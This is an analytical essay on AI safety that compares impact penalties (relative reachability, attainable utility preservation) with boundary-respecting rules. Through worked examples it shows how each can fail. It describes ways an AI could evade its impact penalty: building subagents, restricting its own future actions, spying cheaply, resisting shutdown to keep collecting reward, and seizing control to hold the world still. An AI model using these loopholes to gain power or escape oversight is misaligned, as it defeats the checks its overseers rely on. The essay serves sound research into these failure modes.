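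Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the AI can do, so they penalize another person's loss only if the AI's own abilities change too. Suppose an AI manages a company's shared files, and one employee keeps editing documents it is trying to sort. The AI removes her access. It can still open and change every file, and it can restore her access with one command, so the penalty is close to zero no matter how long she is locked out. The robot that locks a person in a room gets a small penalty for the same reason.

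A low-impact AI can also do harm by making an option much more expensive without removing it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted relative reachability counts the time it takes to reach a state but not the reward lost on the way. If an AI sold a family's house and could buy it back in one step for twice the money, the measure would count only a short delay. They suggest adding a term for the lost reward. This would help if the AI's reward function included the money, but the function may not include money that belongs to the family.

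The future-tasks method has the same gap, because it protects only the AI's ability to do what people might later ask. The employee wants to edit the files herself. An AI that would make any edit she requested has preserved that ability and still taken away her control over her work.

The obvious fix is to measure what the affected people can reach or achieve, so that removing the employee's access would count as a large impact. But the AI would need a model of each person's abilities, and the designers would have to decide whose abilities count, so they would face some of the same questions as the designers of a boundary.

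### Spying

An AI can violate someone's privacy by reading their diary while changing almost nothing outside itself. In the usual mathematical setting, a Markov decision process, the agent already observes the full state of the world, so reading the diary teaches it nothing and changes nothing at all. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead bases attainable utility on the agent's beliefs, so new knowledge can at least affect the score.

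Even then, the penalty for spying can be tiny. Suppose a diary contains the code to a safe, and one auxiliary reward function gives the AI 1 point for opening the safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, an AI that has read the diary is one step from opening the safe, which is worth 0.99. An AI that hasn't read it is two steps away, reading and then opening, which is worth about 0.98. Reading the diary therefore changes attainable utility by only about 0.01. If the owner instead typed the code once and the AI had no other chance to learn it, watching her would change the value from 0 to 0.99. The penalty is therefore large when the AI takes its only chance to learn a secret, but small when it could also learn the secret later. If no auxiliary goal involves the safe, or anything else the diary helps with, the penalty is zero either way.

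Designers could include the AI's memory in the state. If the AI can't forget what it has read, it can no longer reach any state in which it doesn't know the code, and relative reachability penalises that loss. But the AI would get the same kind of penalty for reading a cookery book. To single out the diary, designers would have to tell the AI which information is private.

### When doing nothing is harmful

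In Krakovna's example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and the penalty for spilling coffee in the car depends on the impact measure. Relative reachability adds no penalty for the spill, because the crash caused by inaction would already have made clean seats unreachable.

Attainable utility can do worse. Suppose one auxiliary reward function gives a point for each step the car can drive and another gives a point for each step the seats are clean. With a discount factor of 0.9, each is worth 10 while things go well and 0 after a crash. If the AI steers safely, both values are 10 higher than in the baseline, so a measure that counts gains gives a penalty of 10. If it also ruins the seats, only one value is higher and the penalty falls to 5, so the AI would have a reason to spill the coffee.

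Inaction rollouts remove this reward for damage but don't protect the seats. In the rollout, the AI steers once and then does nothing, so the car crashes a moment later in both futures. The two futures therefore look alike whether or not the AI has spilled anything.

Rollouts can also make a safe action look dangerous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a 2021 review of such penalties, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but doesn't let the agent prepare to land. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, for example by having it continue with its current policy.

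The inaction baseline, which assumes the AI has done nothing since it started, is no safer if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Lindner and colleagues say experts could design a safe default policy for each task, but this takes a lot of work and isn't always possible. They consider the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control, and think researchers must solve it before using impact penalties on those tasks. This seems right, and those tasks include many in which a mistake would matter most, such as running a power grid.

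### Acting through a second agent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on low impact, describes a way for an AI to avoid the penalty entirely. A robot in a gridworld earns 1 point the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could get any robot onto a red button, which stands in for an ability the designers want to hold constant. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so with discount factor γ its attainable value is γ⁸. It can also assemble three parts lying beside it into a second robot, or subagent.

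With the stepwise inaction baseline, if the first robot stays idle once the subagent is running, the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could trigger a penalty, and the robot can avoid that by programming the subagent to stand still for its first two turns and then act freely. During construction and at activation, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable value doesn't change.

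Inaction rollouts restore some of the restriction. According to *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, they effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the robot creates the subagent. The penalty then compares the first robot's abilities with those it would have if it had built nothing.

This still leaves a loophole if the penalty counts gains in ability. In Armstrong's example, the short route to the blue button passes within eight moves of the red one, so a robot that took it would get a penalty for becoming more able to press the red button. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns, or by staying where it is and sending a subagent down the short route, which needs nine. With γ at 0.99, the corridor is worth about 0.75. If the robot spends five turns building the subagent, the subagent's route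 is worth about 0.87.

The subagent passes right beside the red button without raising the penalty because it won't obey an order to press the button, so the first robot, still eight moves away, can't get it pressed any sooner. Pressing the button would still raise the penalty, but a rule against being able to press it has become a weaker rule against pressing it. For a real AI, this would be like replacing "do not acquire the means to take over the power supply" with "do not take over the power supply".

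A penalty on losses is harder to evade with a subagent. If the first robot has to give its legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button itself, so to avoid the penalty it must keep a subagent that would press the button on request. Armstrong concludes that, with the inaction baseline, subagents mostly defeat the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which is to limit gains of power, but don't defeat relative reachability. Both measures fail with the stepwise baseline.

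An AI can lower its impact penalty without building another robot. The penalty measures what the AI could do later, so the AI can reduce it by restricting its own later actions. If Armstrong's robot could disable its ability to turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself, because it could no longer turn towards the red button.

One fix would be to count the subagent's abilities as the AI's own, but the measure would then have to recognise subagents. Armstrong asks how this would apply to a boulder that the AI has set rolling past the red button. Like a subagent with fixed programming, the boulder can't decide to turn.

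As another repair, Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the AI for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. He reasoned that an AI gains power in order to achieve its own goal. A subagent that helped with the task would then raise the penalty. Armstrong replied that the AI could program the subagent to hold the AI back for one turn if it finished building the subagent on time, but not if it finished a turn late. At each step, the AI would then expect the same reward whether it kept building or paused, so the penalty for building would be zero.

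Krakovna objected that this version could not prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, and that an AI using it might either do nothing or pursue its reward, depending on the size of the penalty. Turner accepted that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped. Armstrong's argument relies on worked examples and mathematics, so it doesn't show how easily a trained agent would find the loophole. But a software agent may be able to build a subagent just by starting another program.

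### Harm that reward pays for

Relative reachability limits the penalty for any single step. The measure is an average of losses that are each at most 1, so the penalty can't exceed β. Setting β to 70 is enough to make the robot leave the door unlocked in the locked-door example, but the robot would still give up every option it had for a reward of more than 70. Armstrong and Levinstein recommended limiting the reward instead of the penalty.

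*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes further by ranking five separate objectives, with the task reward last and low impact just above it. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can outweigh a higher objective. This prevents the AI from causing harm in exchange for more task reward, but a strict ranking could rule out making the omelette, as a constraint would.

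The AI can't avoid the penalty by dividing one harmful act into smaller ones. Suppose nothing changes unless the AI acts, and its attainable value for some goal goes from V₀ to V₁ and then to V₂. The triangle inequality gives

|V₀ − V₂| ≤ |V₀ − V₁| + |V₁ − V₂|

The two separate penalties therefore add up to at least as much as the penalty for making the whole change at once.

Damage can still accumulate if the reward for each harmful step exceeds its penalty. Suppose a delivery robot gains 3 points at each house by knocking over a flowerpot, and loses 2 as a penalty. It comes out 1 point ahead each time, so it will break pots at a thousand houses if it delivers to that many. The total penalty grows with the number of broken pots, but the total reward grows faster, so the penalty doesn't limit the damage.

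An early version of AUP had such a limit. Turner measured impact in units of a small reference act, such as making one paperclip, and gave the AI a budget of N units. The AI's utility was between 0 and 1, and the total penalty was the number of units used divided by N, so any plan that used more than N units was worse than doing nothing. Past impacts counted against the budget until the end of a long period, which could be a century. This would eventually stop the delivery robot. But designers would have to choose N, and each robot would have its own budget, so a thousand robots could together use a thousand times N units.

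Choosing the penalty weight β is difficult for the same reason. In constrained optimisation, a suitable penalty weight can lead to the same solution as a cap on total impact, so designers could choose the cap first and work out β from it. They would still need to know how much impact the task requires.

On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna shared Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that lowering β step by step could skip the useful range. Lindner and colleagues make the same criticism. Krakovna would tune β in simulations that resemble the place where the AI will work.

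According to Turner, lowering the weight β would be safe if the measure penalised every catastrophic plan at least, say, ten times as much as the most impactful plan that the designers want the AI to carry out. If both plans earn the same reward, the useful one becomes worthwhile at a β at least ten times as high as the catastrophic one, so designers who halve β each time would reach the useful plan first. Meeting this condition wouldn't prevent harms that the measure ranks too low, such as locking the person in.

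Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the AI to ask its designer for feedback instead of only reducing its reward. A person could then decide whether the task justified the impact. This looks like the most practical way to handle harm that the AI would do because the reward outweighs the penalty, although the AI would never ask about the locked door unless the penalty were high enough.

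### Blocking good changes and holding the world still

A penalty can also prevent changes that people want. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the AI would close the plant if the weight were high and make the same choice of reaction if it were lower. The AI would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. Mass is a much cruder measure than relative reachability or AUP, but those measures have the same problem unless designers choose weights or goals that reflect which changes are good.

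The inaction baseline causes a related problem, because an AI that has cured a disease gets a penalty for the patients who survive. Krakovna proposes rewarding the AI for as long as the good result lasts, but Lindner and colleagues argue that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the AI to ignore the result's harmful effects. The reward would also give the AI a reason to resist being switched off after it finished the task, since it would still be collecting reward.

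Turner calls an AI's tendency to keep the world from changing "clinginess". The interference in the sushi gridworld was a mild case, and a more capable AI could go much further. An impact measure could then cause the kind of takeover it was meant to prevent. Krakovna warned that, unless interference is solved, an AI might try to take control of its environment to keep it stable and to stop people from eliminating options.

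The baseline has to separate the AI's effects from everyone else's, and Turner saw a dilemma in this. An AI penalized for every change has a reason to stop other people from changing things, but if changes made by other people don't count, it has a reason to get them to do its damage.

Krakovna's test for interference is that an AI with no task should do best by doing nothing. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this identifies the best policy but doesn't rank the others, which matters once the AI has a task. Krakovna agreed that the definition was incomplete.

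In a chaotic world, each step the AI takes may eventually change the weather, so every action would lead far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect the penalized AI to do nothing at most settings of the penalty. At a low enough setting it would act, but the penalty might not distinguish causing a hurricane from causing an ordinary change in the weather. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because the weather is a broad feature that small disturbances can alter. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI's actions, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular histories. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

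Designers could exempt effects that are too chaotic to predict from an impact measure, but a very capable AI might predict some of them and use them deliberately. Krakovna and Filan discussed an AI that serves someone apricots instead of biscuits to change how he votes. Krakovna tentatively suggests requiring the AI to act in ways people can understand, which would discourage it from relying on such long chains of events.

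### Turner's reply about the scope of AUP

Turner would accept that AUP misses some of these harms. He designed it to stop an AI from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, and he argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI may avoid breaking vases anyway because it knows that people would object. It would do so only while people have power over it, so he gives priority to stopping it from gaining power.

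The reply works well for the vase, the coffee and the employee's files, because these harms are limited and people would notice them and could correct the AI afterwards. It works less well for spying, because people can't object to spying they don't know about. An AI that quietly collected passwords would also gain the kind of power that AUP is supposed to limit, yet the penalty is small for any password it could have read later anyway.

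The reply also does not answer Armstrong's example, in which a subagent gains power while the penalty stays low. Turner agrees that an AI able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP, and he does not know of a design that removes the incentive to do so. AUP's scope also includes harm done when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for a major gain of power.

Turner says his conjecture about power and catastrophe concerns agents in the real world and isn't relevant to SafeLife. AUP's success in SafeLife is therefore evidence that it reduces ordinary side effects, but he now makes no promise about those. Krakovna remarked that if she cared only about the green patterns in SafeLife, she would take little comfort in knowing that the agent that destroyed them had not been seeking power.

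She also doubts that catastrophes generally require a gain of power. Her example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Turner's version based on the AI's main goal would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which improve its ability to do its job, but not for causing the pandemic. The original AUP might do better, since a pandemic could reduce the AI's ability to pursue some auxiliary goals, but only if those goals depended on people being alive.

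## Which harms can a boundary-respecting AI still do?

A rule against crossing boundaries would stop an AI from secretly sedating someone, but an AI can also hurt people by changing the world around them. In his January 2024 post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Chris Lakin asked readers for examples of harm to an agent that don't pierce its membrane. One reader listed seven acts and asked which would count as piercing. Dalrymple answered using his prediction-error criterion, which tests whether an act makes an ordinary model of the person fail to predict her where a model with access to her surroundings would succeed.

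| Act | Does it pierce her boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distracting her by speaking | probably not | speech reaches her through her senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all her food sources | almost surely not | food needs a separate goal |
| Withholding a cure while she is dying | definitely not | failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | probably | people can normally walk to nearby streets |
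| Giving her food that she would have bought anyway | probably not | she keeps her usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement she just saw | definitely not | the offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing her the advertisement | maybe | it depends on whether the advertisement works like ordinary ones |

Some of these verdicts have limits. Dalrymple sees no basic difference between sound and touch, so a noise loud enough to injure someone would pierce their boundary even though they hear it. The verdict on concrete applies only to a person who was free beforehand, so more concrete around someone already imprisoned would not count, because they already could not leave.

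Dalrymple may no longer hold all these views. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes his later turn from formal verification towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist.

### Ruined surroundings

The verdict on food makes sense if the model of a person covers only her body. That model includes what she eats, so it predicts that she will weaken and die without food. A model that also includes the burnt fields predicts this no better.

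But Dalrymple's verdict on the concrete relies on a wider model, which includes her ability to walk around the neighbourhood. Such a model could also include her ability to find food. Suppose it gives a 99% chance that she will eat on any day when she looks for a meal. If an AI destroys all the food, the model's error on such a day rises from 0.01 bits to 6.64, while the error of a rival model that accounts for the empty shops stays at about 0.01. The act then scores about 6.6 bits, as much as the secret injection. Dalrymple could reply that she walks with her own body, whereas eating depends on farms and shops, but leaving a house also depends on doors and streets. The two verdicts differ because of what he includes in the model, and the criterion doesn't specify what to include.

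Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI could make food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its work. The same participant imagined an AI that adds a little toxic gas to the atmosphere. One such AI would do almost no damage, but a billion could make the planet uninhabitable. A threshold for each AI's own breaches would not prevent this if every AI stayed below it.

Dalrymple's remedy is to give the AI a handful of positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit to live in. This is probably the best available answer for necessities that everyone shares, but someone has to write the list, and the AI has no reason to protect a necessity that the list leaves out. An AI under a prohibition alone can always comply by doing nothing, whereas a positive goal gives it a reason to act, and it might run a pipe across someone's land to supply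 water.

Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, that the requirements people give the AI will usually conflict. Stakeholders would have to bargain over these requirements. They expect this bargaining to be politically difficult, because someone must first decide who the stakeholders are and how much weight each receives.

Designers could instead widen the boundary to include property, as one contributor to the discussion suggested for the food case. The reader who had listed the seven acts replied that the food sources belong to a farmer, not to the person who depends on them. Burning the crops would breach the farmer's boundary, which might be enough to stop the AI. But if the AI bought the crops at a fair price and then burned them, people would still starve without any breach of property rights.

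Widening the boundary also makes it depend on local law. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* saw this as an advantage because designers could match an AI to boundaries the law already protects instead of deriving new ones. But the AI would also inherit the law's gaps and injustices, and it would need to know whose law applies.

Neither positive goals nor property rights protect things that belong to no agent and that nobody needs for survival. An AI could break the ownerless vase, flatten an uninhabited mountain or erase the last copy of an anonymous poem. Impact measures do better here because they can penalize a permanent loss regardless of who suffers it.

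### Withheld help and dependence

Dalrymple said that withholding a cure breaches no boundary. Another reader asked whether this is true even if the disease is about to breach the patient's boundary and the cure would prevent it. It is true if the criterion covers only the AI's own acts, because the disease would have done the same damage without the AI.

An AI that defended boundaries, like Dalrymple's night watchman, would have a reason to hand over the cure, at least if the disease counted as a violation. But the version that *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* describes minimises the number of violations, so it would also have a reason to commit one violation to prevent several others.

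The same issue came up in the comments on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. One commenter argued that breaching a boundary can be right, giving the example of killing Hitler in 1940. Someone replied by suggesting that the theory might need a rule such as minimising net violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. The worry is reasonable, since such a rule would allow breaching a person's boundary whenever doing so reduced net violations.

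The commenter who raised the Hitler case also described a way to destroy humanity without breaching anyone's boundaries. An AI could automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stop maintaining the systems that keep them alive.

Dalrymple's verdicts seem to allow every step. The AI may give people food they would otherwise have bought, as long as they can refuse it. It may later fail to help them. By then, stopping is the no-op, which always scores zero.

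Designers could compare the outcome with a world in which the AI had never taken over the economy. People in that world would still know how to grow food, so the comparison would show the AI's part in the disaster. But using this comparison could also make the AI very hard to switch off or replace, because any harm that followed would count against the AI.

A reply in the same discussion widens the boundary to include agreements. When Alice makes Bob a promise, he plans around it, so she takes something from him if she breaks it. An AI that had agreed to support people and then stopped would be committing a kind of theft. The wider boundary covers an AI that made a promise, but the AI in the example could have offered its services without promising to continue. To cover that case, designers would have to treat people's reliance on the AI as an agreement, and decide how much reliance is enough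 and how much notice the AI must give before it stops.

### Persuasion

Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the boundaries concept. His criterion compares a person's behaviour with a model of ordinary human life, and ordinary life already contains a lot of manipulation. An advertisement would therefore pierce people's boundaries only if it had unprecedented power over them. The criterion would allow familiar kinds of advertising, which he thinks are already "pretty bad".

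An AI could do great damage without crossing any boundaries. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a familiar kind of advertisement will persuade 2% of viewers to take out a loan they will regret. If an AI shows the advertisement to 50 million people, about a million will take out the loan. The model's prediction error won't rise, because this is the number it predicted.

Under the verdict on the bad trade, an AI is also allowed to exploit any weakness it did not create. A lender could therefore leave the advertising to another company and have its own AI find people who had just seen the advertisement.

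Dalrymple proposes two more rules. One would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AI supervisors of roughly human ability, running in isolation, would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would prevent most persuasion, but the AI also couldn't warn people about a fire or explain the risks of an operation. It couldn't ask for consent either, so people would lose the most natural way to open their boundaries to it. One reader doubted that anyone would adopt the ban, because advertisers profit from persuasion and countries use it against one another.

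The other rule would apply a criterion for deception that a writer called Mariven has proposed, which would still let an AI speak honestly. But applying the criterion requires a model of what people believe about the world, and Dalrymple accepts that describing minds in terms of such beliefs is not entirely accurate. A rule against deception also might not stop an advertisement that contained only true statements but led people into bad loans.

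Some contributors would rather make people harder to influence. One argued that an easily distracted person should usually become less distractible instead of blaming others, because people who can declare their own boundaries can use them to make unfair demands. The contributor made an exception for extreme cases, such as blowing an airhorn in someone's ear. Better defences would help against familiar advertising. They would help least against a very capable AI, which might be far better at persuasion than people are at resisting it, and that is where people most need protection.

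### Hurting Steve through other minds

In the most severe objection to the idea, Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knows. He uses an AI to create minds that Steve would care about, then makes them suffer. Steve never finds out, and his thoughts and actions stay exactly as they would have been, so infiltration and prediction error are both zero for him. Bob doesn't need to spy on Steve either, because he knows from memory what Steve would mind.

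Whether this harms Steve depends on whether something a person never learns about can make his life worse. Many people would say it can, for instance if someone secretly mistreats his child. If they are right, no measure of what happens inside Steve's boundary can detect every harm to him.

The created minds are the clearer victims. If the AI had to respect their boundaries too, it could not attack them in order to hurt Steve. Designers would then have to decide which artificial minds deserve protection, and protecting them might still not be enough. Suppose Bob arranges for a mind to be built that is in constant pain from the start. An accurate model of that mind would predict the pain, so the suffering might cause no prediction error.

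Another commenter raised the simpler case of killing someone's family. A rule that protects everyone forbids this, because the relatives have boundaries too. Participants also considered giving a family or a friendship a boundary as a group. This might protect a friendship from an AI that separates the friends without injuring either of them. But companies, parties and cities would also qualify as groups, so someone would have to decide how much weight each gets and when a group may break up without anyone having wronged it.

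The commenter who proposed the Steve case expects people to find patches for it, but doubts that patches would help against a clever AI trying to hurt Steve. People can close only the loopholes they think of, and the AI could think of others. The commenter compares this to keeping an AI in a box by fixing every flaw that humans can find.

The commenter applies this argument only to an AI whose goal is already to hurt someone. An AI whose goal is to move a box across a room has no reason to search for ways to make Steve miserable, and a boundary with a few loopholes might constrain it well enough. For a hostile AI, the commenter thinks designers should change the goal by giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. This seems right, but it means designers still have to specify a good goal, and boundaries were supposed to make that less urgent.

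### When a boundary blocks help

Respecting a boundary can also prevent an AI from doing good. Kolly and Segerie quote Dalrymple as saying that his architecture probably couldn't be used to make sure people don't die of cancer. A tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket, so an AI would have to cross the boundary it was protecting to remove the tumour. Dalrymple expected the architecture to work against violence and pandemics, which reach people from outside.

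This division depends on where a threat starts, not how serious it is. An AI could filter a virus out of the air without touching anyone, or prevent some cancers by removing asbestos from buildings. But once the disease is inside the body, the AI can't cross the skin to treat it, even if the cure would be easy.

Even the outer boundary is less clear than the contrast between cancer and pandemics suggests. Another participant in the discussion of Lakin's post observed that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The participant could not explain why only the virus's entry would be a violation without mentioning what the cell prefers. A model of a healthy cell might distinguish the two, since it would predict what the cell does with sugar but not what it does after a virus takes over. But this depends on a definition of "healthy",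 which already contains much of what people want the boundary to protect.

If designers could formalise consent, it would solve the problem for a patient who asks for surgery, but not for someone who collapses in the street and can't agree to anything. An AI that pressed on her chest to restart her heart would be acting directly on the inside of her body. A strict rule would forbid this, and because omissions don't count, the AI could let her die without breaking the rule. Presumed consent would allow the rescue, but only if the AI could judge what she would have wanted, and boundaries were meant to avoid relying on people's preferences.

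### The sceptic's dilemma

One commenter on Lakin's post suspected that every definition of a membrane allows easy ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it, is unworkable because other agents pierce it all the time, or both. For example, if someone defined her membrane as her entire state, any harm to her would pierce it, but so would everyone she met. Ordinary interactions would then require her implied consent, and the commenter argues that this consent, rather than the membrane, would determine which actions are acceptable.

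The definitions discussed so far give the sceptic considerable support. Each one in the table allows a serious harm, and each forbids something harmless or helpful unless designers add an exception such as consent.

| What counts as a breach | A harm it allows | A harmless or helpful act it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any infiltration above zero | locking a person in while she watches | walking past her, which warms her slightly |
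| Prediction error in a model of her body | enclosing her house in concrete | removing her tumour at her request |
| Prediction error in a model that includes finding food | showing her a familiar but harmful advertisement | buying the last loaf before she reaches the shop |
| Entering her body or property, or breaking an agreement with her | buying all the food and burning it | crossing her lawn to return a lost dog |
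| Any change to her entire state | secretly hurting minds she cares about | saying hello |

The problem in the last row is worse than the sceptic supposed, because even a membrane that covers everything about a person doesn't protect her from the harm that Bob does to Steve.

A threshold would excuse some of the harmless acts, such as walking past someone. It works less well for the loaf, because prediction error measures surprise rather than harm. If the model was 99% sure that she would find bread, failing to find one loaf scores about 6.6 bits, the same as finding no food anywhere that day, so any threshold that excused the missing loaf would also excuse the day without food. Designers would have to weight the errors by how much they matter to her.

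Thresholds cause a similar problem in moral philosophy. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) considers AI systems that follow deontological rules, which forbid certain acts even when breaking them would have better consequences. If a rule forbids every act that has any chance of causing serious harm, the AI can do almost nothing, because almost every act carries some chance. If the rule forbids only acts above a certain level of risk, the level is arbitrary. The rule also gives the AI no reason to choose the less harmful of two forbidden acts, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction.

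The distinction between acting and failing to act also doesn't make such an AI predictable. D'Alessandro discusses an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that, on common deontological assumptions, people should do as little as possible. Everyday actions slightly change when children are conceived, which changes who comes to exist, and those people will suffer and cause harm. An agent that does nothing allows such harms but doesn't cause them. D'Alessandro favours the reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. A boundary rule could adopt the same exception, but the AI would then have to estimate risks to people as well as detect boundary crossings.

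None of this proves that every definition must fail. Someone replying to the sceptic objected that the sceptic had made a claim about all membranes without giving a general argument. Another contributor conjectured that a rule about the membrane that ignores what is inside will very probably be either too weak to protect the agent or so strict that it frustrates the agent's own preferences. The contributor called this a counting argument, meaning that it applies to most of the rules someone could write down. Designers don't choose rules at random, so they might still find an exception that is good enough.

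A membrane still determines when an AI needs consent, so the sceptic's claim that consent makes the membrane unnecessary is weaker. An electrician, for example, asks a customer's permission before opening her door, but not before driving past her house.

How much the remaining gaps matter also depends on what people expect from the rule. The sceptic asks for a near-guarantee of safety, while Lakin describes an intact membrane as the bare minimum. Dalrymple compares his aim to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. According to Kolly and Segerie, he hopes for requirements that keep people safe for a few weeks until someone finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

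Growing dependence on automated systems and the build-up of pollution would be less of a threat over a few weeks, but an AI could still ruin the harvest or poison the air in that time. Those are the acts most likely to kill everyone without clearly counting as a boundary breach, so Dalrymple's plan needs the positive goals even for its most modest aim.

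## Is boundary respect more principled, or a special case of low impact?

Both approaches fail to prevent some serious harms, so comparing the harms they miss can't show whether one is more basic. Critch thinks boundaries are more basic, and that much of what researchers call avoiding side effects is respect for boundaries. But respect for boundaries could just be low impact, measured by what the affected person can do rather than by what the AI can do.

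### The case for boundaries

In their plan for Encultured AI, Critch and his co-founder Nick Hay claim that designers can often restate minimising side effects as respecting boundaries. They call boundaries more specific than constraints, which can forbid anything, because a boundary marks out where a living system operates.

The five side effects in Turner's gridworlds give a rough test of whether side effects can be restated as boundary violations. Bumping a person off the grid clearly crosses a boundary. Disabling the off switch might cross one if the designers' power to correct the AI deserves protection, and blocking the pallet might if it belongs to the person waiting for it. Pushing a crate into a corner or breaking a vase crosses nobody's boundary. The restatement therefore covers one to three of the five and leaves out some effects that impact researchers set out to prevent.

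Critch and Hay also believe that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to transfer across species and scales. They cite research by the biologist Michael Levin on gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells. Opening and closing these channels can make healthy cells form tumours and cancerous cells behave normally, without any change to their genes. They also mention people who have learned to live among lions or bees, though as an illustration rather than strong evidence. These examples support the claim that living things manage boundaries at many scales. They give less support to a rule that an AI could adopt, because living things respect boundaries selectively, as a lioness does when she protects her cubs but kills a zebra.

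In his December post, Critch extends the idea to the question of when an AI should stop. An impact measure addresses only whether the AI has done too much, but the AI also needs to know when it has done enough, which researchers call the problem of mild optimisation. Critch thinks that for many tasks, "enough" means enough to keep a living or life-supporting system working, such as enough food for a person, enough money for a business, or enough road repairs to protect cars and their passengers. Since he already ties "too much" to violating the boundary of such a system, the same concept would define both.

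This works better for feeding a person than for proving a theorem, where no living system sets the amount. It can also bring in unstated values. Critch thinks a Markov blanket can describe the boundary of the beautiful park in his road-building example. But a patch of thistles beside a motorway could have an equally good Markov blanket, so the boundary doesn't explain why the road should avoid the park but not the thistles.

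Critch also treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, so he avoids saying that people prefer an AI to respect boundaries. This might help when preferences can change. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising beliefs from new evidence, but Critch knows of no comparable rule for revising preferences, other than asking people which rule they prefer. An AI told only to satisfy people's preferences could comply by changing them. A boundary around a person's thoughts would at least restrict how the AI could do that, although it would still allow persuasion.

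His other argument is that boundaries are easier to observe than preferences. Different observers can often check a boundary by counting the bits of information that variables share, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour. For this reason, he expects boundaries to play a special part in bargaining. Two neighbours, for example, can agree on a fence without knowing each other's tastes.

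One reader objected that preferences are also part of the world, and could be fully visible in a system whose source code anyone can read. The reader accepted that human preferences usually lie hidden inside a boundary, which makes the boundary easier to find than the preferences. That seems right for skin and fences. The claim is less convincing for the formulas in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, because they define infiltration for an observer who already knows the person's inner state, so an outsider can't measure it without first seeing inside the boundary.

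Critch hopes that boundaries describe how the world is really divided up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as deeply controversial, since boundaries might instead come from people's minds or shared conventions. The answer may differ from case to case, because Critch's examples include both cell membranes and national borders, and borders depend far more on convention.

### Measuring the person's options

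Designers could express boundary respect as an impact measure by keeping the formula and changing whose abilities it counts. In the value-difference form, they could measure how easily the protected person can reach each position instead of how easily the AI can reach each state.

In the locked-door example, the person can be inside the room or outside it, and in the baseline she can reach both positions. Breaking the vase doesn't change which positions she can reach, so it scores 0. Once the robot locks the door, she can reach only the inside, so without discounting the score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The new measure reverses the earlier order, since breaking the vase scored 0.5 and locking the door scored 0 when the formula used the AI's own reachability.

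This calculation assumes that the robot does nothing after locking the door. If it would instead open the door whenever she asked, leaving would take her one extra step. With a discount of 0.9, the reachability of the outside would fall only from 0.9 to 0.81, and the score would be 0.045, compared with 0.45 if the robot ignored her. The measure can therefore distinguish a robot that confines her from one that lets her out when she asks, which the AI's own reachability can't do.

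Designers should compare the places a person can go one by one rather than just count them. Krakovna and colleagues objected to empowerment because an agent could destroy one option and add another without changing the total. Similarly, a robot that locked a woman out of her bedroom and opened a cupboard for her would leave her with as many places to go as before.

Researchers have tested agents that take other agents' abilities into account, so the idea is practical as well as theoretical. It also comes closer than infiltration to what people mean by freedom, because the score stays at 0.5 after she notices the lock. But a few more cases show that it still differs from boundary respect. The scores below use no discounting.

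| What the robot does | AI's reachability | Person's reachability | Boundary respect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the ownerless vase | 0.5 | 0 | no breach |
| Locks her in | 0 | 0.5 | breach |
| Locks her in at her request | 0 | 0.5 | no breach |
| Locks her out of an empty room | 0 | 0.5 | no breach, unless the room is hers |
| Persuades her honestly that a storm is coming | 0 | 0 | no breach |
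| Gives her a drug that makes her believe a storm is coming | 0 | 0 | breach |
| Scans her thoughts without asking | 0 | 0 | breach |

If an impact measure counts the positions a person can reach, locking her out of a room scores the same as locking her in, because either way she loses one of two positions. The measure also counts a shop closing for the night as a loss to everyone in town. Designers could give less weight to losing access to a room that isn't hers, but they would first have to know which rooms are hers, which is what a boundary was supposed to determine.

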